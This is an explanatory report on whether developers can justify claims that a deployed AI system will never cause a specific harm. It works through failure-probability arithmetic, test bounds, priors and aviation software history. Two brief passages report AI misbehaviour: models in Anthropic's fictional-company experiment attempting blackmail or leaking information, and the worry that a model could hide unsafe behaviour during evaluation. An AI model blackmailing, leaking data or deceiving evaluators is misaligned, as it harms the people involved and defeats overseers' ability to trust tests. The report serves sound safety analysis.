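# Can AI developers justifiably claim that a deployed system will never cause a given harm?

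## What does a developer claim by saying a system will never cause a harm?

AI developers often make public claims about what their systems will not do, and some of those claims concern one particular harm, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison gas. Here, a developer is anyone who builds or deploys the system and makes public claims about it. Whether a developer can ever justifiably say "never" is partly a question of statistics and engineering, and partly one of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and good reasons for belief.

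Whether a developer can safely claim that a system won't cause a harm depends partly on how many uses the claim covers. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a certain harmful answer each time someone sends it a question. If the developer tells one person, about to send one question, that she won't get that answer, the claim looks about as safe as any claim about the future. Telling the public that nobody will get it in the next billion questions looks reckless, even though the chatbot and the evidence about it are the same.

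A billion is a realistic number here, even a small one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026) reports that outside developers can reach 1.2 billion weekly users through ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's own records to count 2,627 million messages a day in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. That count covers only consumer plans, not business, enterprise or education accounts. The paper also reports that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 1.2 billion people write at that rate, they send around 4.4 billion messages a day. This is a rough estimate, since habits change, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

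Developers test a system on far fewer queries than it handles in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. They warn that a model can look safe throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

### Five ways to hear "never"

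Take the sentence "This assistant will never give a user instructions for making chlorine gas." A listener could reasonably hear any of these in it:

- The assistant cannot do it. No question and no run of bad luck would bring the instructions out.
- None of the interactions in the whole deployment will produce the instructions.
- This interaction, the one the listener is about to have, will not produce them.
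- The developer designed the assistant not to produce them.
- The rate at which it produces them is negligible.

The rest of this report is mainly about the never claim, which is that none of the N interactions in a deployment will produce the specified harm. Most people would probably take "the system will never cause this harm" to mean this, and it matches the goal that some safety researchers set themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the field's mission as making sure that catastrophic failures never occur, and calls this an "evidence-of-absence problem" because the researcher has to justify a claim that something will not happen.

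Saying that a system cannot cause a harm is a stronger claim than saying that it never will. An assistant that cannot produce harmful instructions under the conditions of its deployment will not produce them, but one that could produce them may also, by luck, never do so. Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’*, an article about the risk warnings in the AI company Anthropic's stock-market filing, draws the same distinction. Anthropic's chatbot Claude had generated the answer "yes, in principle", and the newspaper told its readers to take this as a statement that the danger could exist, not as a prediction of catastrophe. Saying that a harm *could* happen is a weaker claim than saying that it *will*, so a developer who denies that it could happen makes a stronger claim than one who denies that it will.

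"Cannot" is also hard to defend for a bare language model. Chatterji and colleagues describe such a model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over next words. Each answer is a series of draws from such distributions, so the same question can get different answers. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour, and they found that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses can sometimes get useful instructions if someone repeats it often enough. A developer who wants to say "cannot" would probably have to point to something outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain answers before they reach the user.

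The claim that a single interaction will not cause the harm is much weaker than the claim that the system never will. It follows from the stronger claim, since whatever is true of all N interactions is true of each one. It is hard to infer the stronger claim from the weaker one.

A claim about how a system was designed describes the developer's aims and methods. Chatterji and colleagues explain that after a chatbot's main training, developers usually add a further stage that includes "safety" constraints against certain classes of response, especially those they deem harmful or dangerous. A developer can therefore truthfully say "we designed it not to do this" both before and after the assistant does it, because one failure would show only that the design didn't fully work.

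A claim that a failure rate is negligible can also remain true after a failure. Navaie notes that commercial aviation has a design target of less than a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Navaie offers this as an analogy and warns against borrowing the number, because AI researchers lack the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that would make it meaningful. For a single flight, such a rate sounds like "never." But an assistant that answers a billion queries a day, with one failure per billion queries, would fail about once a day on average. The developer's claim about the rate would still be accurate, but a claim that the assistant would never fail would be false after the first bad answer.

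### Filling in the blanks

Nobody can assess the chlorine sentence as it stands, because too much of it is blank. Jones and colleagues have a notation that makes the blanks visible. People send the system queries x₁, …, xₙ, which come from some distribution of queries, and the system returns outputs o₁, …, oₙ. A function B marks each output with 1 if it shows the behaviour in question and with 0 if it doesn't. Their question is how likely it is that B(oᵢ) = 1 for at least one i. The never claim is the opposite case:

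B(oᵢ) = 0 for every i from 1 to N.

To make this claim, a developer has to specify what B is, how large N is, who sends the queries, and what system answers them.

The harm, B, has to be defined carefully. For the chemical cases, Jones and colleagues tried three measures: the probability that the model produces one specific harmful sentence, the probability of a telltale keyword at the right place in that sentence, and the probability that the keyword appears anywhere in a freely sampled answer. The keyword measure gave higher probabilities than the whole-sentence measure. So one model has several failure rates for "instructions for making chlorine gas", depending on what counts as instructions, and a developer could report the lowest one without lying.

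N, the number of interactions a claim covers, depends on the period. At a billion queries a day, a claim about one year covers 365 billion interactions, and a plain "never" has no end date. The daily figure also changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

N also depends on what counts as one interaction. In *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked about search statistics and whether each of 20 prompts in one conversation counts as a query. For a harm claim, the developer can count either prompts or conversations, as long as it does so consistently. A billion prompts might be 50 million conversations of 20 prompts each, and the chance of a failure per conversation is then up to 20 times the chance per prompt.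 Quoting the chance per prompt next to the number of conversations makes the deployment look much safer than it is.

A never claim has to cover different users, who ask different things. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's adoption data. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) adds that multimedia requests have reached 7.8% of messages, and that in France and Czechia the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. A developer who checked a claim against typed English questions has evidence about a shrinking part of the traffic. Some users also *want* the harmful answer. Navaie holds that a safety researcher must show what a system "cannot be made to do", which includes what it does when people deliberately try to get around the safeguards. A never claim that leaves out such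 attempts may be worth making, but it is much narrower, and the developer should say which claim it is making.

The last blank to fill in is which system the claim covers. ChatGPT, for example, is a product whose underlying model changes. Chatterji and colleagues report that between its launch and September 2025 it ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, among others, with occasional updates to the weights (the learned numbers inside the model) and to the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every query). A developer who says without qualification that the product will never do something is making a promise about models that nobody has built yet. Someone could at least gather evidence for a claim limited to the version now in service, with its present filter and tools, until the next update.

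Stating the harm, the period, the users and the conditions makes a claim narrower and less impressive, but also makes it possible to assess. Navaie points out that the inputs and outputs of a capable AI system are effectively unbounded, so no programme of tests can "close the denominator of the failure probability". Stating these limits doesn't remove that problem, since people can still type anything, but it at least defines what the probability measures.

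### Harmful outputs and harmed people

"Cause a harm" is also ambiguous. Jones and colleagues count it as a failure if the model outputs the instructions, no matter who reads them, but in ordinary speech, people worried about harm usually mean that someone gets hurt.

A system can behave harmfully without causing harm, and harm can also occur without harmful behaviour. The person who receives the chlorine instructions may be a tester, a chemistry teacher, or someone who never acts on them. In research from June 2025 that Gulf News describes, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies with access to emails and sensitive information. Some of the models attempted blackmail or leaked information, but Anthropic wrote in its report that "No real people were involved or harmed in any of these experiments."

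An answer that no classifier would flag can still hurt someone. For example, an otherwise sensible reply about a medicine might give the wrong dose.

So finding harmful outputs, or finding none, does not show whether the system harmed anyone. Claims about outputs and claims about harm also need different evidence. A developer can, at least in principle, search its own records for outputs of a specified kind. To find out whether anyone was hurt, and whether the answer was the cause, it would have to learn what happened after the user read the answer. Claims about outputs are easier to define and check, and both examples below count outputs.

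### Two assistants with the same failure rate

Both of these assistants are inventions, and much tidier than anything real. Each of them answers one billion queries a day.

In the sampling assistant, every answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing the harm, independently of every other answer. This chance comes from the way the model samples its words, not from a hidden defect that an engineer could find.

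In the filtered assistant, a filter stands between the model and the user. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer shipped a faulty filter. If it did, each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the harm. If the filter is sound, the harm cannot occur at all. Someone who doesn't know the state of the filter should therefore put the chance of harm in any one answer at

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

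the same as for the sampling assistant. The average number of harmful answers per day is also the same, namely one. But the sampling assistant gets to that average with a harmful answer on some days, none on others, and now and then two or three. The filtered assistant gets there by way of a 999 in 1,000 chance of none, ever, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of about a thousand every day.

Most readings of "never" don't distinguish between the two assistants. Both developers could say that they designed the system to avoid the harm, quote the same tiny failure rate, and give a single user the same odds. But the claim that the system cannot cause the harm is false of the sampling assistant and very probably true of the filtered one. The claim that it will never cause the harm also distinguishes between them, because the chance of at least one failure in a deployment depends on more than the average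 rate.

They also differ in what a developer could learn by inspection. The filter is already either sound or faulty on the day of release, and an engineer who took it apart might learn which. She would then revise her estimate from one in a billion to zero if it was sound, or to one in a million if it was faulty. Inspecting the sampling assistant would not change its probability.

### Believing, knowing and asserting

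Suppose the developer of the sampling assistant announces that the assistant will give no harmful answers tomorrow, and it happens to give none. The announcement was true, but most people would still feel that the developer had no right to make it. Epistemologists have terms for what the announcement lacked.

Someone believes a claim when they take it to be true. Their belief is justified when they have good enough reason for it, even if it turns out to be false. Knowledge requires the claim to be true, and the believer must not have been right by luck. Navaie uses a reliabilist account of knowledge from philosophy, where a belief counts as knowledge only if it was formed by a process that reliably produces true beliefs.

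Asserting a claim means presenting it as true, and so inviting other people to rely on it. A flat assertion has no hedge such as "probably" or "as far as we have tested". Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker must know what she flatly asserts or only be justified in believing it. Either way, she can be held responsible for an assertion in a way that she can't for a private belief. For example, Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over what it told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, though the case is still untested in court.

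There are three views of how good a reason must be to justify a claim. The difficult cases are claims that are very probable but not certain. Many people, for example, are reluctant to say flatly that a given lottery ticket will lose. On the statistical view, a claim is justified when it is probable enough on the evidence. A stricter view requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers call this safety, but here it is called *modal safety* to distinguish it from the safety of AI systems. The third view requires *normic support*, which a claim has when its falsity, given the evidence, would be abnormal and would need a special explanation.

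## How likely is at least one failure across a whole deployment?

On the statistical view, a developer who wants to make a never claim first needs to know how probable it is that the claim is true. The easiest way to work this out is to ask how likely it is that nothing goes wrong. If one interaction produces the harm with probability p, it passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, two in a row pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one failure is

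1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here p is the *per-query failure probability*, and the whole expression is the *deployment-wide failure probability*. When p is tiny, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the expression is almost exactly

1 − e^(−Np),

where e is about 2.718. Only the product Np matters, and Np is simply the expected number of failures. A system that is ten times safer and gets ten times the traffic is exactly as likely to fail somewhere.

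For the sampling assistant, Np is 1 for each day's queries, so the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The chance of a week without a failure is e⁻⁷, which is less than one in a thousand. Over a year, the expected number of failures is 365, and the chance of having none is e⁻³⁶⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹.

The expected number of failures is close to the probability of at least one failure only when the expected number is small. An expected 0.05 failures, for example, means a 4.9% chance of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and write that 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε = 1. They are right that such a model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. But if ε is exactly one in a million,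 the probability of at least one harmful output in a day is about 0.63, not 1.

A developer can also run the calculation backwards. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of any failure in a year at a billion queries a day. Then e^(−Np) must be at least 0.95, so Np can be at most 0.0513, and

p ≤ 0.0513 / (365 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

That is about one failure in seven trillion queries, a rate about 7,000 times lower than the sampling assistant's. Even at that rate, the claim that the system will never cause the harm has only a 95% chance of being true for one year.

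### Some queries are much riskier than others

So far every query has had the same p. In reality, a request for a pancake recipe is much less likely to bring out a nerve-agent synthesis than a prompt that someone has spent a week designing for the purpose. If query i has its own failure probability pᵢ, and the failures are still independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short.

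Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. When every pᵢ is small, it is close to 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the pᵢ, or the expected number of failures. A small fraction of queries can account for most of S. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's billion queries each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the harm, and the rest each have a one-in-a-trillion chance. The risky 1,000 contribute 1 to S and the other 999,999,000 together contribute about 0.001, so one query in a million accounts for 99.9% of the expected failures.

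If a developer can find and block those thousand queries, the chance of a failure on a given day falls from 63% to 0.1%. But over a year, the remaining queries still give a 31% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues note both that risk is often concentrated in the worst queries and that low probabilities can compound with scale. The worst queries may also be hard to find, since Angell and colleagues report that even innocent rewording can shift a query's chance of harm by several orders of magnitude.

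For a fixed list of queries with independent failures, replacing each query's probability with the average can understate the chance of at least one failure but can't overstate it. In an extreme case, one query each day is certain to produce the harm and no other query can. The average is still one in a billion, but the chance of a failure that day is 100%, not the 63% calculated from the average. If each query is instead drawn independently at random from a fixed mix, the average gives the right answer, because every query has the same chance of being a risky one.

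### Failures that come together

Dropping the assumption of independence makes a bigger difference, and it can push the answer down as well as up. The filtered assistant can fail only if its filter is faulty, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. It would then produce about a thousand failures a day, and the chance of getting through a day without any would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance of at least one failure in a day is therefore

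1/1,000 × (1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 1/1,000,

or 0.1%. For a year it is still 0.1%, because a faulty filter would almost certainly have shown itself on the first day and a sound one never fails. The two assistants look the same over a few queries and then separate:

| Number of queries | Expected failures, either assistant | Chance of at least one: sampling assistant | Chance of at least one: filtered assistant |
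|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000001% | 0.0000001% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 1 billion (a day) | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 365 billion (a year) | 365 | almost 100% | 0.1% |

So the average failure rate isn't enough to decide whether a "never" claim is justified. If an average of one query in a billion fails, the chance of at least one failure in a day of a billion queries could be as low as one in a billion, if all the day's queries fail together or none do, or as high as 100%, if exactly one fails every day. Multiplying the number of queries (N) by the average failure rate (p) gives an upper limit on this chance however the failures are related, but for the sampling assistant's first day that limit is already 100%.

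These two assistants each produce an average of 365 harmful answers a year, so someone who cares about total harm should be indifferent between them. But someone who wants to say "never" should much prefer the filtered one, provided there is good evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure. All of its expected failures come from one unlikely case, though that case would be very bad if it happened.

Real systems probably have some failures of each kind. The same model answers everyone, so any flaw in it is present in every conversation. When someone posts a way around the safeguards, thousands of people may try it within hours.

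### Chance in the system, and uncertainty about it

The sampling assistant's one-in-a-billion figure reflects chance in the system, while the filtered assistant's mostly reflects the developer's uncertainty about the filter.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a model's random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting value (the seed) into numbers that look random. If the seed, the model, the input and the numerical details of the computation are fixed, so is the output. Strictly speaking, then, the sampling assistant's "chance" is also ignorance, in this case of the seed. But if every answer gets a fresh seed, learning one seed helps predict only one answer, while learning that the filter is faulty changes the odds for every later answer.

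A developer who doesn't know p has to average over the values it might have, and the order of the steps matters. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that p is one in a trillion, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it's one in a hundred million. Her average value for p is almost exactly one in a billion. If she puts that average into the formula for a billion queries, she gets 63% again. Yet neither of the values she takes seriously gives anything like 63%. The low value gives a 0.1% chance of at least one failure, and the high value gives 99.995%. She should work out both and then weight them:

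0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.99995 ≈ 0.10.

The correct probability of at least one failure is about 10%. Over a year it rises to about 38%, because even the low value of p gives a 31% chance of failure over that period.

If the developer is unsure of p, using its average value overstates the probability of at least one failure across the deployment. The average includes all ten failures expected on a bad day, but one is enough to make the never claim false. Using only the most likely value of p is more dangerous because it understates the probability. The developer would report a 0.1% chance of a failure that day, which is a hundred times too low, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that she is wrong about p.

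### Can a language model's chance of failure be zero?

A bare language model that samples from its full output distribution has some chance of producing any given text. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Since e to any power is greater than zero, every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the probability of stopping there. These are finitely many positive numbers, so their product is also positive.

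Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, note that this holds even for strings of tokens that could never occur in the training data. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, never receives the word "the" in training as "t" followed by "he", because its software always encodes the word as a single token, but the model still gives the split version some probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain that training encourages models to give every word a little probability, because the penalty for an unexpected word grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero.

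But "some chance" can be extremely small. If a harmful text has 100 tokens, and each has a one-in-a-thousand probability given those before it, the whole text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. No deployment will ever be large enough to make that text likely to appear. The softmax argument therefore refutes the claim that such a model *cannot* produce the text, but by itself barely weakens the claim that it never *will*. To support the second claim, a developer needs to know the total probability of all the texts that would count as harmful, and measurements on real models suggest that for some queries this is far from negligible.

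Many systems use truncation sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95%. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, a document starts with "Donald" and GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 95% removes every other continuation.

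Truncation can therefore make a particular text impossible for a particular prompt. It is still a poor basis for claiming that a system cannot produce harmful text, because it removes tokens for being improbable, not for being harmful. The allowed tokens also depend on the preceding text, so a different prompt may make the same harmful text possible again.

A developer can go further and have the software always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. For a fixed prompt and a fixed computation, the chance of harm is then either 0 or 1, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating the same prompt. The remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will send a prompt that causes harm, and with billions of varied prompts, someone may well do so.

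Even greedy decoding is less deterministic in practice than in theory. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that these differences can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close.

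In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the answer from the model Qwen3-8B changed from the 58th token onwards when its prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. The answer stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128, so the test shows that such a change can happen but doesn't measure how often. Changing the number format has a larger effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran six small models in two common 16-bit formats on identical hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts got different outputs. A developer who tests in one format and deploys in another has therefore tested a slightly different system.

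### Reliability over the next n tasks

In software engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will run without failure for a given period in a given environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to language models in a method called HIP-LLM. It defines R(n, π) as the probability that the next n tasks all succeed, where π is the operational profile, the mix of tasks that users bring. If each task is one interaction and a failure is the specified harm, R(N, π) is the probability that the never claim is true for a deployment of N interactions. The chance of a failure in a single task, 1 − R(1, π), is a special case, and the paper criticizes earlier statistical work on language models for considering only that case.

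The profile matters because a model can be good at one kind of task and bad at another. In their experiments, where a failure is just a wrong answer, GPT-4o correctly answered about 91% of one set of yes/no questions and about 55% of a set of reading-comprehension questions. Its estimated reliability at "reasoning" depended heavily on how many of each they assumed users would ask.

Since nobody knows the true success rate θ, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues average θⁿ over the possible values of θ rather than raising the average θ to the power n, as in the two-value example above. They also use a range of starting assumptions about θ, so their method gives a range of answers. For the four models they tested, the expected chance of success on one task was about 0.80 to 0.87, and the chance of succeeding on all n tasks fell steeply as n grew. Even a model with a constant success rate of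 0.87 would complete ten tasks without a mistake only about a quarter of the time.

All this assumes that the tasks are independent once θ is fixed. The filtered assistant meets that condition. Its success rate is either 1 or 0.999999, depending on the state of the filter, and once that state is fixed, each answer succeeds or fails independently of the others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues get independence by counting whole tasks instead of single prompts and assuming that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

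They exclude long-context work and agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and act over many steps, because one task there can change the odds for the next. Hydari and Iqbal explain that within an agent, a single sampled token can lead to a different tool call, whose result changes the state from which the agent takes its next step. For example, an agent that saves a wrong dose in its notes may repeat the error every time it reads them.

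Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are to memory. They put 300 questions to a model in one unbroken session, then recalculated their estimates with the success rate on those questions raised from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945. The estimates changed smoothly. But this mainly tests what happens if memory changes the average rate, and a claim that a system will never cause a harm also depends on whether failures cluster. To account for clustering, they suggest models with hidden states, in which a session can enter a state where failures become more likely and stay that way for a while.

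## How low a failure rate can clean tests establish?

So far the failure rate p has been a given. In practice a developer has to estimate it, usually by sending the system many queries and counting the bad answers. For a rare harm the count will often be zero. That is the best result a test can produce, but p may still be above zero.

If m independent tests each fail with probability p, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^m. The larger p is, the luckier a clean run would be. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

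(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean tests, for example, the bound is about one in a thousand. In medicine, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) reminded surgeons who claimed to have done a series of operations without a death that a complication that had not occurred could still happen.

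*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model has no failures in 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 174. With no failures in 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, the bound is one in 701. If a system received a billion queries a day and one in a thousand resembled those prompts, a failure rate of one in 701 would mean about 1,400 harmful answers a day. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

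The "95%" describes how often the method gives a correct bound, but it's easy to misread as the probability that p is below the bound. Suppose a thousand developers each run m tests, and all their systems have a failure rate just above 3/m. About 50 of them will get a clean run by luck and announce that p is below 3/m. That is within the 5% error rate the method allows, yet all 50 announcements are false. To say how probable a low p is after a clean run, a developer also needs some view of how probable it was before the tests.

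The bound is also not an estimate of p. If the sampling assistant passes a million tests, the bound is three in a million, which is 3,000 times its true rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how treating the bound as an estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their own best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure understated the risk.

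### From one query to a year of traffic

A never claim covers N interactions, so the developer needs a bound on Np. For the chance of any failure to be below 5%, Np must be at most 0.0513. Clean tests show, with 95% confidence, that p is at most 2.996/m. Putting the two together,

N × 2.996/m ≤ 0.0513, so m ≥ 58.4N.

The developer needs about 58 clean tests for every interaction that the claim covers. This is feasible for a small deployment, since a claim about 10,000 uses takes 584,000 tests. The sampling assistant handles 365 billion queries a year, so a claim about one year of traffic would take about 21 trillion clean tests. At a billion tests a day, testing would last 58 years, and the sampling assistant would fail about 21,000 times during that testing.

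If a test costs as much to run as a real query, the tests cost 58 times as much as running the service for the whole period. Cheaper computing lowers both costs but doesn't change that ratio.

### The chance that the next queries are clean

The 58N result contains two separate 5% allowances, one for an unlucky test run and one for a failure in deployment. A Bayesian calculation gives a single probability that the next N interactions will be clean. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the developer thinks about p before testing. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, m clean tests lead to the posterior density (m + 1)(1 − p)^m. Averaging the chance of N clean interactions over that density gives

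∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N (m + 1)(1 − p)^m dp = (m + 1)/(m + N + 1).

When N = m, this is just over one half. So after a clean year, the developer should give roughly even odds that another year with the same traffic will be clean. To reach 95%, she needs about 19 clean tests per interaction. She needs fewer than 58 because she now averages over all the values p might have, including very low ones, instead of assuming the highest plausible one.

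The uniform prior is a strange one to hold, though, because it implies that the assistant is as likely as not to give the harmful answer more than half the time. Winkler and colleagues show how much the choice of prior matters after a clean run. In their example, none of 167 patients reacts badly to a new contrast agent for X-rays. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. Statisticians have several priors meant to express ignorance, and the Bayesian bound ranges from 1.8% to almost zero depending on which one they use. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on experience with the old agent, which harmed 0.15% of patients, and this prior gives a bound of 0.11%.

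All of these priors belong to the beta family, which has two parameters, a and b. The smaller a is, the more of the prior lies close to zero. When m is large, the chance that the next N interactions are clean is approximately

[(b + m)/(b + m + N)]^a.

| Prior | Chance that the next m are clean after m clean tests | Clean tests needed for a 95% chance that N are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1) | 50% | 19N |
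| Jeffreys, another "ignorance" prior (a = 0.5) | 71% | 9.3N |
| Contrast-agent prior (a = 0.042) | 97% | 0.4N |

A developer who used the last row's prior for her assistant would be assuming, before running any tests, a 49% chance that p is below one in a billion. Most of her confidence would come from that assumption and very little from the tests. The same is true of a prior that gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so she would need independent grounds for using either prior.

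### The argument over aircraft software

Software engineers debated this question in the early 1990s, when aviation rules called for a less than one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

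They then looked at two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. An input that is hard for one programmer is often hard for another. Showing that shared failures are rare enough requires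 testing for them directly, which takes as much testing as before. An AI developer who multiplies the model's failure rate by the filter's miss rate also assumes independence, but a request in an obscure language might well defeat both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. In one of their examples, an engineer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing can conclude that it is as likely as not to run for a million hours without failing only if she gave it a 46% chance of doing so beforehand. In another example, she needed to start at almost 50%. A good track record with earlier products can't add much confidence either. If all n products made by a method have succeeded, and the engineer started out ignorant of the method's success rate, the chance that the next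 one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes.

Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. The exception doesn't cover a busy chatbot, which receives inputs rapidly. In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that how much a developer can establish depends on the system, the claim, the confidence required and the money available. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test set-up was realistic and the check on each answer was reliable.

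Littlewood and Strigini also report that some engineers they respect reject failure probabilities for design faults and would rather rely on good practice. They reply that anyone who recommends one practice over another still has to argue that it makes accidents less frequent. This seems right, and their original argument still holds. A developer can rely on something besides testing but then has to show how much it adds.

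### How AI tests differ from deployment

The rule of three assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones. In the earlier example, a thousand risky queries a day accounted for almost all of the expected failures. A test set that left them out could produce no failures in hundreds of billions of queries and give a bound far below the true rate. Real failures can be just as concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that about 82% of one model's failures on one problem occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A tester who never tried 2/7 would miss most of those failures. The researchers use such patterns to estimate low failure rates with fewer tests.

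Users who want the harmful answer also change their queries in response to the safeguards, so last month's sample may not represent next month's queries. The model may also behave differently when tested. Navaie warns that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, in which case a pass could even be a sign of deception. More tests of the same kind wouldn't rule this out.

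The model also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit in advance on how much worse it makes the program. The only way they see to regain confidence is another long run without failures. A developer who retrains a model after each bad answer therefore can't carry over the earlier clean tests. This alone rules out a 58-year test for products that change models every few months.

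Tests can also easily lose independence by repeating prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model by repeating 90 prompts. It found failures, but if all 9,000 answers had been clean, the bound on the average failure rate for those 90 prompts would have been one in 3,000. The test would still have sampled only 90 of the prompts users might send. Even if those 90 were chosen at random, about 3% of users' prompts could produce the harm every time, and the test would have had a 5% chance of missing them all.

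Running a few prompts once each is not enough to establish a low failure rate. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was close to zero after a few runs per prompt, then rose and settled only after more runs. A developer needs many different prompts to represent what users ask, and estimating the failure rate on any one of them takes many runs.

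### A grader that misses some failures

Someone or something has to decide whether each answer contains the harm. With millions of answers this is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. If the grader catches a share s of the failures, the developer sees failures at a rate of sp instead of p. After m tests with no failures reported, the bound on p is therefore

3/(sm).

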